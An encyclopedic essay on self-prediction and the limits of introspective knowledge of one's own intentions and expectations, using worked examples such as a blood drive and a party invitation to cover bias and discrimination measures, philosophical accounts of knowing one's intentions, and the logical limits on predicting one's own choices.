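# Self-prediction and the limits of introspective knowledge of one's own expectations and goals

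## What a report of an expectation or intention can get wrong

A person who says "I will finish the report by Friday" makes several claims at once. One is that she now intends to finish, meaning that she has settled on doing so. She also expects certain things of the world, for instance that a colleague will send the figures on Wednesday, and she predicts her own behaviour over the coming days. Usually she also implies that the report will get done because she intends to do it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. She may fully intend to finish and be wrong about the colleague, or she may finish on Thursday night only because her manager came and stood by her desk.

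Employers, doctors and pollsters often ask people about their plans and expectations, and researchers now ask language models (AI systems that generate text) such questions too. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied how far to trust the answers, but they have worked mostly in separate literatures and sometimes use different words for the same things.

An expectation is what an agent thinks is likely, with some degree of confidence, whether or not the agent puts it into words. Economists usually treat it as a subjective probability. For example, the speaker might give the figures a 90% chance of arriving on Wednesday. A stated expectation is one the agent reports when asked. A revealed expectation is one an observer infers from the agent's choices, given assumptions about what the agent wants. If the speaker books a train for Friday evening, she seems to expect to be free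 by then. But *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) points out that the same choice can fit many combinations of wants and expectations.

An intention differs from a desire in being a commitment to do something, and it normally guides planning and action. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), people tend to keep their intentions without reconsidering them, and they plan from them by working out the means. Someone who intends to finish a draft by Friday turns down a dinner on Thursday and decides which part to write first, but she need do neither if she only wants to finish, however strongly. A goal is an outcome at which an agent's behaviour aims, whether or not the agent can name it. For example, she might arrange her week around avoiding one difficult chapter without ever noticing.

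A self-prediction is an agent's forecast of its own future or hypothetical behaviour. Philosophers disagree about how closely it is tied to intention. Paul Grice observed that it is odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". Some philosophers take this as a sign that intending to do something partly consists in believing that one will do it, while others explain the oddity differently. In everyday cases, commitment to an action and confidence that one will do it at least seem to vary independently. For example, a smoker on her fifth attempt to quit can be wholly committed and still put her chances at one in three.

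Introspection is a way of learning about one's own mental or internal states that is not open to an outside observer. Philosophers generally restrict it to states that are going on now or have just passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives the example of a voter who cannot know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November, though she can perhaps introspect how she feels about the election today. A self-prediction may begin from an intention that the speaker finds in herself, but she must also judge how long the intention will last and what will get in its way. For much of that judgement, she is no better placed than a colleague who has watched her miss deadlines.

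The remaining term, privileged access, usually combines two ideas in philosophy: that a person's knowledge of her own mind is especially secure, and that she can reach it by a method nobody else can use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) separates the two, and Winokur's *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* (2022) keeps "privileged" for the security and calls the special method "peculiar". For experiments, which need a definition that is easier to test, an agent has privileged access when it has information about itself that an observer with the same behavioural evidence would lack. A person could have such information and still be wrong about herself fairly often. Years of studying her own habits could also make her right nearly always without it.

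### Five ways a report can fail

Suppose Friday comes and there is no report. The speaker may have been insincere. She may have known that she would not start before the weekend and wanted her manager to stop asking. In that case, her statement was false even though she knew what she expected and intended.

She may instead have misidentified her own state, mistaking a wish, or a feeling that she ought to finish, for an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on self-knowledge gives the example of Kate, who believes her therapist when he tells her that she distrusts her mother. In fact Kate trusts her mother, so she is sincere but wrong about an attitude she currently holds. People make similar mistakes about their reasons, as the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977. A sincere but false account of one's own reasons, intentions or actions is called a confabulation.

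A person may also have had no settled expectation or intention until somebody asked. A colleague who is asked whether she will attend a conference two years from now may think about it for the first time, like the idea and say yes. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, raised this difficulty for the view that people learn what they believe by considering the matter itself, since doing so may produce a new belief instead of uncovering an old one. The colleague's "yes" may be true once she has given it, but an investigator would be wrong to treat it as evidence of what she had in mind the day before, because the question led her to form the intention.

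Asking people about an expectation or intention can also change their behaviour without creating a new one. In an article on MarketingProfs, a marketing trade site, researchers reported that surveying customers about their purchase intentions raised later buying among those with positive intentions and lowered it among those with negative ones. They inferred that the survey had made people more likely to remember and act on intentions they already had. A trade-press summary is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, measuring an intention changes the behaviour that the investigator then observes.

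The state may also change after the report. On Tuesday the client postpones the meeting, and the speaker sensibly drops her deadline. On Bratman's account, intentions resist reconsideration but can still be revised, and a person who never revised a plan would be worse off. Her report on Monday was still accurate, because it described the intention she had then.

Finally, she may have an intention but not act on it. At noon on Friday she still means to finish, but she has spent the week answering email. *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review by Sheeran and Webb, starts from the observation that people do not always do what they intend. *How we are misinterpreting physical activity intention* lays out a scheme in which exercise researchers call people who intend to exercise but don't "inclined abstainers", and people who exercise without having intended to "disinclined actors".

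The empty desk on Friday fits all of these histories. It also fits one in which her report was accurate. She may have intended to finish, said so truthfully, correctly put her chances at 85%, and then caught the flu. A report of an expectation can be accurate even when the expectation is false. For example, "I expect the figures on Wednesday" is true if the speaker does expect them, whether or not her colleague delivers them.

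When people do what they said they would do, it is just as hard to tell whether an intention led them to do it. Someone who was insincere may still do it under pressure. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, a man intends to skip breakfast and does skip it, but only because he forgets about it, so his forecast comes true without his intention having caused it.

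Investigators need evidence beyond the outcome to tell the histories apart. If they suspect insincerity, they can pay people for accurate answers or remove their reasons to impress. If they suspect misidentification, they need independent evidence of the speaker's state at the time of the report, such as whether she turned down other work, since a real intention should have shaped her plans. They can test whether the question created the answer by varying its wording or by asking only some people. They can ask again on Thursday to distinguish an intention that has lapsed from one that persists without effect. Few studies do all of this, and many record only what people said and what they later did.

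### Bias, discrimination and the outside predictor

Sackur (2026), in *Introspection*, recounts a dispute among early experimental psychologists over whether thoughts can occur without any sensory image. Both sides agreed that the question was empirical, but they relied only on trained observers' introspective reports. With no outside check, the debate ended in a standoff between one person's introspection and another's. Cognitive scientists still collect such reports, but they treat them as data to explain rather than taking them at face value. Self-predictions are easier to study in one respect, because other people can observe whether the predicted behaviour happens.

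Self-predictions can be tested in three ways by counting how often the predicted behaviour occurs. The first test measures bias, the difference between the average predicted rate of a behaviour and its actual rate. The second measures discrimination, which is how well the predictions separate cases in which the behaviour occurs from cases in which it does not. The third compares self-predictions with those of an outside predictor, such as a friend, a statistical rule or, for a language model, another model.

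Take an invented blood drive. The organisers ask 100 people whether they will donate, and then keep a tally.

| | Donated | Did not donate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they would | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Said they would not | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The predicted rate is 80% and the actual rate is 55%, so the bias is 25 percentage points. This is a net figure, because the thirty people who wrongly said yes are partly offset by the five who wrongly said no. If thirty people had erred in each direction, the bias would have been zero even though sixty people were wrong about themselves.

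For discrimination, compare the rows. Of those who said yes, 62.5% donated, against 25% of those who said no. The correlation between answer and behaviour puts the same fact on a scale on which 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match:

(50 × 15 − 30 × 5) / √(80 × 20 × 55 × 45) = 600 / 1,990 ≈ 0.30

So the answers greatly overestimate turnout, but they still help predict who will turn up. An organiser who ordered supplies for 80 donors would waste a good deal, but could still use the answers to decide whom to telephone. Manski (1989), in *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, criticised fellow economists for generally ignoring stated intentions after seeing that they often diverged from behaviour.

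His paper also shows that a bias of this size need not mean that anyone misjudged herself. Suppose that every respondent knows her exact chance of donating and, when asked for a yes or no, gives the answer more likely to prove right. If all 100 people have a 51% chance, all 100 say yes and only about 51 donate, even though no one has made an error. In this best case, perfect self-knowledge requires that at least half of those who say yes go on to act and at most half of those who say no do. With 80% saying yes, the overall rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. The blood drive data are consistent with all of these limits. So are the answers that American women gave in 1970 about having more children. By 1975, 66% of those who intended to had done so, as had 12% of those who did not intend to.

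The blood drive's 25 points may therefore come from the form of the question. If each person who said yes had privately put her chance at 62.5%, and each who said no at 25%, the average of their private figures would be exactly 55%, with no bias left. Asking for probabilities is the remedy Manski considered, and it makes bias far easier to interpret. (*Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* extends his limits to surveys that offer several ordered answers instead of two.)

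The limits also depend on respondents regarding the two kinds of error as equally bad, and on their outcomes being largely independent of one another. The first assumption fails if saying no to a blood drive feels shabby. The second fails if, for example, a snowstorm closes the donation centre and makes all 80 yeses wrong at once.

Neither bias nor discrimination directly shows whether people have privileged access, because they might predict their own behaviour from evidence that anybody could use. Suppose the organisers also have last year's records. Sixty of the 100 people gave blood last year; all sixty now say yes, and 45 of them donate. Of the forty who did not give last year, twenty say yes and twenty say no, and five in each group donate. The totals are the same as in the earlier table. But a rule that predicts that only last year's donors will donate is right about 75 people, while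 the people themselves are right about 65, and its bias is 5 points instead of 25. Last year's donors all say yes, and one in four of the others donates whichever answer they give, so an organiser who has the records learns nothing more by asking. If eight of the twenty others who said yes had donated, and only two of the twenty who said no, the answers would have added information to the records, even though the rule would still have been more accurate overall.

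It is therefore more informative to test whether adding a person's self-prediction improves an outside predictor's forecast than to test which of them scores higher. She may have information about herself that no observer has, yet weigh it so badly that a crude rule predicts her behaviour better than she does. Even if her answers do improve the forecast, the reason may be that she knows she has a flight booked that day, which anyone who had seen her calendar would also know. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle held that a person's advantage in knowing herself is at most one of degree, and comes from always being there to observe her own behaviour. Unless the outside predictor has the same behavioural evidence as she does, a result in her favour is what Ryle would have expected.

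## Philosophical accounts of how people know what they intend and expect

On Monday a friend asks Ruth whether she will go to a party on Saturday, and she says yes almost at once. To answer the same question about her, her friend would have to consider how often she goes to social events, whether she likes the host and how tired she has looked lately. Ruth doesn't seem to do any of this. Ryle thought that she and her friend differ only in how much of her behaviour they have seen. Other philosophers have argued that she has a way of answering that he lacks, and their accounts differ on when people will predict themselves well.

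### Knowing by deciding

In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe claims that people know their own intentional actions without observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she meant to exclude inference from evidence as well as looking. She leads up to this claim with examples of bodily movement. A person can usually say without looking that she has bent her knee, and she can say without observation why she gave a start. If she has a muscular spasm while falling asleep, she knows without observation that it happened, but not what caused it.

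The same sentence about the future can state a decision or a forecast. Anscombe's example is "I am going to fail this exam", and *Intending is Believing*, by Marušić and Schwenkler, adds the details. A student who hasn't studied is estimating her chances, while one who thinks that failing will impress somebody she likes is stating an intention. Asked "Why?", the first gives evidence that she will fail and the second gives her reason for failing. On Anscombe's view, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a first-person statement about the future expresses an intention when "Why?" applies to it as a request for a reason to act. Ruth would offer Tom's birthday as a reason to go, not as evidence that she will.

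Anscombe also compares a shopper who carries a shopping list with a detective who follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the shopper's list includes butter but he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and it would be absurd to correct it by crossing out "butter". If the detective has written "butter" when the basket holds margarine, he must correct his list. Ruth's "yes" is like the shopper's list. If she still means to go on Saturday but takes the wrong bus and ends up across town, Anscombe would say that the mistake lay in what she did, whereas an investigator who treats her answer as a forecast will count it as a wrong prediction.

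Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, connected this kind of knowledge with making up one's mind. While Ruth is undecided, she is uncertain what she will do. Once she decides, she is certain, though she may have learned nothing new about her own habits in between. Her certainty therefore rests on her reasons for going. If she had instead concluded from her past record that she was bound to go, she would be treating her attendance as something that was going to happen to her, with nothing left to decide. (Whether a person who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to her own options is a further, logical dispute.)

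It is hard to see how Ruth could learn anything about Saturday by deciding on Monday. One reply is that she knows only that she is on her way to going, in the loose sense in which a person can be crossing the road even if a car is about to hit her. Such knowledge is easy to have, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how many chairs to put out. Anscombe warned against supposing that a person really does, in some special sense, whatever she thinks she is doing. In *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, Ozaltun similarly rejects readings of Anscombe that make an agent's knowledge independent of what happens.

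A more useful reply is that a decision gives Ruth knowledge if her decisions reliably lead to action. The Stanford Encyclopedia attributes versions of this reply to the philosophers David Velleman and Anne Newstead, whose *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff* (2009) also defends the phrase "without observation" against the charge that it is simply confused. But Ruth's friend could also learn how reliable her decisions are, perhaps more accurately than Ruth does.

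If people know their future actions by deciding, Ruth's answer should improve her friend's forecast much more once she has made up her mind than while she is undecided. She should also be better at predicting things that are up to her. She can decide to go to the party but not to enjoy it, so she should have no comparable advantage in predicting whether she will have a good time.

### Whether intending to go includes expecting to go

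In *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971), Paul Grice argued that a person intends to do something, in the strict sense, only if she is sure that she will do it. He supported this with cases such as that of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday. When his listener says that he will enjoy it, the man replies that he may not be there, because the police want to question him that afternoon and he could be in prison by evening. The listener objects that he should have said "if I am not in prison" to begin with.

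He then had to explain why Ruth is sure that she will go to the party. If she becomes sure just by deciding, without enough prior evidence, her decision is what he called "licensed wishful thinking". He proposed that she infers that she will go from her knowledge of the condition of her will and of her ability to get there. On this account her self-prediction is ordinary reasoning from evidence, except that her friend can't directly know the condition of her will.

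Donald Davidson denied that intending to do something requires believing that one will do it. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001) describes a man who presses hard as he writes because he wants to make ten legible carbon copies. He is not at all confident that the tenth will be legible, but if he is in fact producing ten legible copies, he is doing so intentionally. Davidson thought the same must hold for future plans, because someone who can doubt that he is now doing what he intends can surely doubt that he will do it later.

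Grice's listener would treat the copier's intention as conditional, so that he intends to make ten copies if the paper is thin enough, but Davidson objects that there is no end to the conditions the copier would have to add. The pen might run dry or the telephone might ring, and he would be left with the nearly empty "I intend to do it if nothing prevents me". Davidson does accept some conditional intentions. A person may intend to leave a party early if the music is too loud, because her dislike of loud music is her reason for leaving. Being unable to leave isn't a reason for or against leaving, so "if I can" adds nothing to what she intends.

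Davidson also argues that reasons for intending to do something differ from reasons for believing that one will do it. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to shorten the mainsail, because that will keep the boat from capsizing. These are good reasons to shorten the sail, but in themselves they are no reason to believe that he will. Similarly, Tom's birthday gives Ruth a reason to go, but a friend predicting whether she will go would want to know whether she went last year. Davidson attributes the oddity of saying "I intend to go, but I might not" to the act of saying it. When Ruth tells her friend that she will be there, she entitles him to think that she believes it, but she could have the intention without telling anyone.

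In *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman tied intention more closely to belief, holding that an intention is an expectation that tends to make itself come true. Ruth wants to understand what she is doing, so once she expects to go to the party, she has a motive to go. Michael Bratman objected that this motive would apply to too many expectations. If Ruth expects to trip on Tom's front step, her wish to understand herself ought to push her towards tripping. Velleman can reply that this expectation isn't an intention, since she doesn't hold it out of a desire for it to come true, but that doesn't explain why her wish to understand herself has so little effect here. If he is right about the motive, getting people to expect to do something should make them somewhat more likely to do it, even when they have no other reason to.

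Marušić and Schwenkler go further and identify an intention with a belief that one will act, held because acting seems worthwhile. They reply to the carbon-copy case that both intentions and beliefs can be partial. Someone may intend to go to a party while knowing that she might just stay in and watch television, and in that case both her intention and her belief are weak. Other intentions are firm but limited. Using a notation from the philosopher Luca Ferrero, Ruth's might be:

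Ruth intends to [PRE the party takes place, the trains are running] (go IF she does not have the flu, IF Tom has not invited her ex)

She couldn't go if the conditions after PRE failed, and she would choose not to go if the conditions after IF failed. If Tom cancels or she gets the flu, she stays at home without having changed her mind. On this view, when she says "I intend to go, but I might not", her intention and her belief are limited in the same way.

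The analysis is useful for studying broken plans because it separates people who gave up their intention from people whose conditions weren't met. It is less convincing as a reply to Davidson. Marušić and Schwenkler consider a basketball player who intends to make a free throw but often misses, and they add the precondition that he does not shoot it wrongly. He then believes little more than that he will make the shot if he doesn't miss, which is close to the empty condition that Davidson complained about. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* takes a middle position, in which intending always brings a belief with it but the belief is not part of the intention. A more modest proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to Kieran Setiya, is that forming an intention makes a person more confident than she would otherwise have been. This version is also the easiest to test, because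 researchers can ask people for a probability before and after they decide.

The dispute matters most when the evidence is against the speaker. Suppose Ruth has cancelled on Tom four times out of five and now promises him that she will come. Marušić (2013), in *Promising against the Evidence*, argues that she can be both sincere and rational. Because going is up to her, her reasons for going help determine what she can rationally believe, and she need not simply adopt the one-in-five chance that her record suggests. D'Cruz and Kalef (2015), in *Promising to Try*, reply that a responsible person who sees a significant chance of failure will usually promise only to try. Marušić's objection, quoted in *Promising to Try*, is that it is unclear what someone who promises to try has committed herself to. People who never promised against the evidence would also have to give up many promises. Brinkerhoff's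 *The Promising Puzzle* (2021) lists promises to stay faithful, to be on time and to quit smoking as examples.

Tom could accept Marušić's argument and still bet according to Ruth's record, because the argument is about what she may rationally believe and doesn't make her more likely to arrive. But it suggests one reason people might overpredict their own good behaviour without misreading their own minds. If Ruth answers "Will you go?" by deciding, she is telling her friend what she has resolved to do, and he would be wrong to treat her "yes" as an estimate of the odds. She might give a much lower figure if he asked how often someone with her record turns up.

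### Answering by thinking about the party

Gareth Evans made a similar observation about belief in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the state of the world, just as I would if asked whether there will be one, rather than search my mind for a belief about war. Philosophers call this transparency, because a person seems to look through the question about her mind to the question about the world. Richard Moran developed the idea in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), and Marušić and Schwenkler extend it to action. In one of their examples, a friend who wants to share a hotel room asks Daniel whether he will be at a wedding. He considers whether to go, thinking about the cost, whether he is obliged to attend and what else he has on that day, and then reports the result as what he will do.

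Sarah Paul thinks that a traveler who goes straight from "I have decided to go" to "I will go" must be leaving out a step. The conclusion follows only if his decisions tend to be effective, and he needs evidence for that. Marušić and Schwenkler reply that no step is missing, because his decision and his belief that he will go are the same state. Their reply explains why the traveler can say whether he will go without studying himself, but a hotel that wants to know whether he will arrive still needs evidence that his decisions tend to be effective.

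Transparency works best for present judgements. Suppose the friend asks Ruth whether she expects to enjoy the party. She thinks about Tom's garden and the people she likes who are coming, concludes that it will be fun and says "Yes, I do." If she accepts that conclusion, she does now expect to enjoy it. Alex Byrne, in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), states the procedure as a rule: if *p*, believe that you believe that *p*. Anyone who follows the rule already believes *p*, so her belief about herself is correct even when *p* is false.

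But Ruth has found out only what she concludes when she thinks about the garden and the guests. She may have dreaded parties for years, and the dread may return as soon as the conversation moves on. A lasting expectation of enjoyment would also show when nobody was asking, for instance if she was pleased when the reminder arrived or turned down an extra shift that evening. Evans's procedure doesn't require her to check any of this. She could follow it, report her present judgement correctly and still give her friend a poor idea of how she will feel at eight o'clock on Saturday. Gertler raised the difficulty that considering the question may create the belief, and here the new belief may also not last.

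Nishi Shah and David Velleman proposed a partial remedy in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005). If Ruth wants to know what she already believes, she should put the question to herself and notice the first answer that comes, before she starts to reason about it. The question would then provoke a response that is evidence about her. This gives up some of what made transparency attractive, because she is now observing herself, if only briefly.

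Moran accepts such cases. He thinks Ruth could learn about her dread from a therapist, but would then know it much as she might know it about another person. For him, transparency is an ideal for someone whose beliefs follow her reasons. Quassim Cassam objects in *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014) that real people are far from this ideal, and that what a person ought to think, given her reasons, is often a bad guide to what she does think. Cassam's point seems more important for predicting behaviour, although it may still be true that people should try to live up to Moran's ideal.

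An investigator could test for transparency by giving Ruth different information before she answers. If she answers by thinking about the party, hearing that her ex will be there should affect her answer more than a reminder that she skipped the last four parties. An observer who was good at predicting her would give those absences a lot of weight.

### Reading oneself from the evidence

The psychologist Daryl Bem turned the view Ryle had defended in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) into an empirical theory, which he called self-perception theory. When the internal signs of an attitude are weak or ambiguous, he argued, people infer the attitude from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A man asked whether he likes brown bread, for example, might say he supposes he does, since he is always eating it.

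Bem used the theory to reinterpret an experiment in which Leon Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a dull task was interesting. The students who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. Festinger attributed this to the discomfort of having lied for so little. When Bem described the situation to other people and asked them to guess a participant's attitude, their guesses followed the same pattern. He argued that the students had judged their own attitudes as an observer would, by reasoning that someone who praises a task for a dollar probably liked it.

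The match doesn't show that the students reached their ratings the way the observers did. The students had also done the task, and might have remembered how boring it was. In 1977 Russell Fazio, Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper proposed that the two explanations apply in different cases. On their account, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour when the behaviour is close to what they already accept, but when it clearly contradicts their views, discomfort leads them to change their attitudes. If this is right, self-perception should matter much more for someone like Ruth when she is lukewarm about parties than when she hates them.

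Peter Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) extends the interpretive view to nearly all thought. He argues that people understand their own minds with the same mental system they use to understand other people. This system can draw on a person's perceptions, feelings, mental images and inner speech, but it has no direct access to her judgements or decisions. Suppose Ruth is considering whether to go to a party, and the words "I'll go" run through her head. She interprets them as a decision so quickly that she doesn't notice she is interpreting. Carruthers thinks she is mistaken, because a decision should settle the matter by itself, whereas the inner sentence leads her to go only if she also believes she has decided and wants to do what she has decided.

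Keith Frankish had defended a different view of such episodes in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). He held that some conscious decisions work through a person's wish to stick to what she has told herself. Carruthers replies that this is not what people ordinarily mean by a decision. That may be right, but whether or not the inner sentence counts as a decision, Ruth's friend could still rely on it if she usually does what she tells herself she will do.

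Other critics appeal to thoughts that seem to involve no words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt gave people beepers that went off at random and asked them to describe what was in their minds just before the beep. Some reported definite thoughts without any inner speech or picture. Carruthers can reply that they interpreted faint sensory cues without noticing, or inferred the thought from the situation, but he could say this about any report. His theory also implies that people who have trouble understanding other minds should have similar trouble with their own, which is easier to test. In *Mindreading* (2003), Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed instead that people have a separate mechanism for monitoring their own mental states, and they argued that some autistic people understand their own minds better than other people's. Carruthers disputes their reading of the evidence.

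If Carruthers and Bem are right, misleading cues should produce sincere but false reports, and people should be as confident in these as in true ones. Carruthers cites experiments in which people defend choices they did not make, and split-brain patients who explain actions whose cause they could not have known. But even if Ruth knows her intentions only by interpreting cues, she can hear her own inner speech and her friend can't. She may therefore have privileged access in the sense that matters for experiments without any direct view of her intentions, so Carruthers could be right even if she predicts herself better than her friend does. To test his theory, an investigator would have to give the friend Ruth's private cues as well, perhaps by having Ruth think aloud.

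### Expectations that are only partly there

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people often go wrong about their current conscious experience, even in calm and favourable conditions. Many people think they see a large part of the scene in front of them in sharp detail, until they try to identify a playing card held a little to one side. He also describes sincerely denying to his wife that he is angry about doing the dishes, after looking for the anger and not finding it. He concludes that she can read his face better than he can introspect.

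One reply is that these are hard cases. Tim Bayne and Maja Spener argued in *Introspective Humility* (2010) that introspection can be trustworthy about some things and unreliable about others. Jorge Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, compares introspection to detecting a faint sound. On his account, people should be more accurate about strong experiences, such as a severe headache, than about weak ones, such as a trace of irritation. This seems a sensible limit on Schwitzgebel's argument, but it helps Ruth little, because her feelings about Saturday may be mild and mixed.

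Schwitzgebel's account of belief raises a different problem, because a report could be unclear even if introspection worked well. He treats a belief as a pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways, and a person can have only part of the pattern. In one of his examples, a professor named Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, yet she is more surprised when a Black student makes an insightful remark than when other students do. He thinks it is wrong to say flatly either that she believes this or that she doesn't.

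Ruth's expectation of going to the party might be like this. She sincerely says she will be there and has told Tom to count on her, but she hasn't bought a present, has agreed to an early shift on Sunday and feels relieved whenever she hears that it may rain. For Schwitzgebel, the question of whether she expects to go may have no simple answer. If she says "yes", her answer comes from one part of this pattern, not from a misreading of some definite state through introspection. It may be a good guide to what she will say to Tom but a poor guide to what she will do on Saturday.

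Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum objected in *Against Dispositionalism* (2018) that a pattern of dispositions needs an explanation. They think beliefs are stored mental representations that cause people to speak and act as they do. Tamar Gendler would say that someone like Juliet does believe in equality but also has a more automatic, habitual response, which Gendler calls an alief, that conflicts with that belief. Schwitzgebel answered in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2021) that philosophers partly have to choose what "belief" means, and that they should choose a meaning that draws attention to how people live as well as to what they sincerely say. This answers Gendler better than it answers Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, since Ruth's relief at the rain still has some cause that a psychologist would want to identify.

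To look for such divided states, investigators would need several measures from the same person in the same week. They might ask Ruth for a probability, check whether she has bought a non-refundable train ticket, and record how she feels when someone mentions the party. If she has one definite expectation, these measures should mostly agree, apart from noise and other influences on each measure. Schwitzgebel's account suggests that in some people they will disagree consistently, with one better at predicting what a person says and another at predicting whether she comes to the party.

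## Logical limits on predicting one's own choices

If a friend tells Ruth that she will skip Tom's party because she skipped the last four, she may go just to prove him wrong. Philosophers have used cases like this to argue that nobody could predict certain choices, however much they knew about the chooser. People often confuse this argument with two others: that working out a decision in advance takes more effort than making it, and that someone who is still deciding can't sensibly assign a probability to her own choice. All three would apply even to a person with perfect access to her own mind, but they support different conclusions.

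### Doing the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, turned the point about defiance into a proof. He imagined a chooser who cares more about falsifying a predictor's conclusion about him than about the difference between his best and worst options. The chooser has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that he would turn left, he would work this out and turn right, making the prediction false. The same reasoning applies to turning right. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

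The chooser in Scriven's proof works out the forecast without being told it. A psychologist therefore can't protect the forecast by keeping it secret, which would normally work.

One objection was that a predictor who knew everything about Scriven would name the one action he couldn't avoid. He replied with a demonstration in which someone guesses aloud whether he will turn his head left or right, and he does the opposite, which he admits is a fairly trivial feat. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is about 1 in 1,000, so Scriven has almost certainly defied a perfect forecast at least once.

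Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that the argument about unannounced forecasts assumes the predictor and the chooser can both have enough computing capacity at once. The predictor needs enough to finish his calculation, or his failure isn't interesting, and the chooser needs enough to copy it. But the predictor has to predict the chooser's calculations too, so each needs more capacity the more the other has. For every chooser there may be a predictor who can finish, and for every predictor a chooser who can finish, without any pair in which both can. (Similarly, every number has a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.) If only the predictor finishes, he is right. If he runs out of time, he has to guess, and a more powerful predictor might have succeeded.

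This seems a good reply for secret forecasts, but it doesn't help with announced ones, because a chooser who hears "left" can turn right without calculating anything. Self-prediction is closer to the announced case, since the forecaster is also the one who will act. But she usually lacks Scriven's motive. People probably want to live up to what they have said about themselves more often than they want to refute it. Some do react against their own forecasts, like a smoker who realises that she will probably relapse and throws away her cigarettes in alarm.

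Two earlier arguments did not depend on the motive. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that a physical predicting machine can't fully predict its own future states, an argument that Takács traces to the logician Kurt Gödel. In Fink's reconstruction in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, making a prediction changes the machine, which then needs another prediction to account for the change, and so on. In 1960 the brain scientist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to people. Suppose an observer knows the state of Ruth's brain and predicts that she will go to the party. If he tells her, her brain changes, but his prediction was based on its state before she heard it. MacKay concluded that the prediction could be correct for a silent observer but could not be claimed to be true for Ruth, whose choice remained open until she made it.

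Fink objects that the observer could make a different prediction that already allows for the effect of telling her. He offers this only as a fallible intuition, but several years before MacKay wrote, economists had worked out the conditions under which such a prediction exists.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

Grunberg and Modigliani asked in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) whether a public forecast could be correct even though people react to it. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year. Let *p* be the probability that Ruth will go, as her friend announces it to her, and let *f*(*p*) be her actual chance of going once she has heard it. His forecast is correct if *f*(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*.

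Suppose that hearing a higher forecast makes Ruth more likely to go:

*f*(*p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*

If her friend announces a 0.5 chance that she will go, her chance becomes 0.65. If he announces 0.65 instead, it becomes 0.725. Each correction changes her chance again, as in Popper's regress, but the corrections get smaller and his figures approach 0.8. He can also find 0.8 directly by solving *p* = 0.4 + 0.5*p*, because the chance he announces must equal her chance after she hears it.

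A mild contrarian might follow the rule *f*(*p*) = 1 − *p*. If her friend announces a 0.7 chance that she will do something, her actual chance of doing it is 0.3. If he keeps correcting his forecast to match, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, but a forecast of 0.5 would be correct.

A correct forecast exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes her chance jump. Since *f*(*p*) always lies between 0 and 1, the difference *f*(*p*) − *p* is zero or more when *p* is 0, and zero or less when *p* is 1. The difference is also continuous, so it must equal zero for some *p* from 0 to 1. Simon, like Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once.

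The result fails for a contrarian with a threshold. Suppose Ruth is certain to go if her friend announces any figure below 0.5 for her chance of going, and certain to stay at home if the figure is 0.5 or more. Every figure her friend could announce is then wrong, because a figure below 0.5 makes her chance of going 1 and any other figure makes it 0.

Scriven thought such jumps were realistic in elections. A candidate might have 52% support, including some voters who want him to do well but not to win. If a pollster announces that he will win, these voters desert him and he drops five points to 47%. If the pollster announces that he will not win, they stay and he gets 52%. No announcement of his vote share can be correct. If the deserters were worth only one point, the pollster could correctly announce 51%. Scriven also noted that Simon's forecaster has to know both how people would vote if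 they heard no forecast and how a forecast would change their votes.

Markets raise similar problems. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, however, shows that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence events. It defines accuracy statistically: predictions are accurate if a set of tests cannot distinguish the outcomes a forecaster describes from those that occur.

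Forecasts can meet some statistical standards and still be useless. Suppose Ruth is the threshold contrarian, and each week her friend tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a 0.49 or 0.51 chance that she will go out. She goes out about half the time, and his average forecast is 0.5, so his bias is close to zero. But she goes out only in the weeks when he announces 0.49. If Ruth is the mild contrarian, the correct forecast of 0.5 isn't much better, since it doesn't indicate whether she will go out on a particular Saturday.

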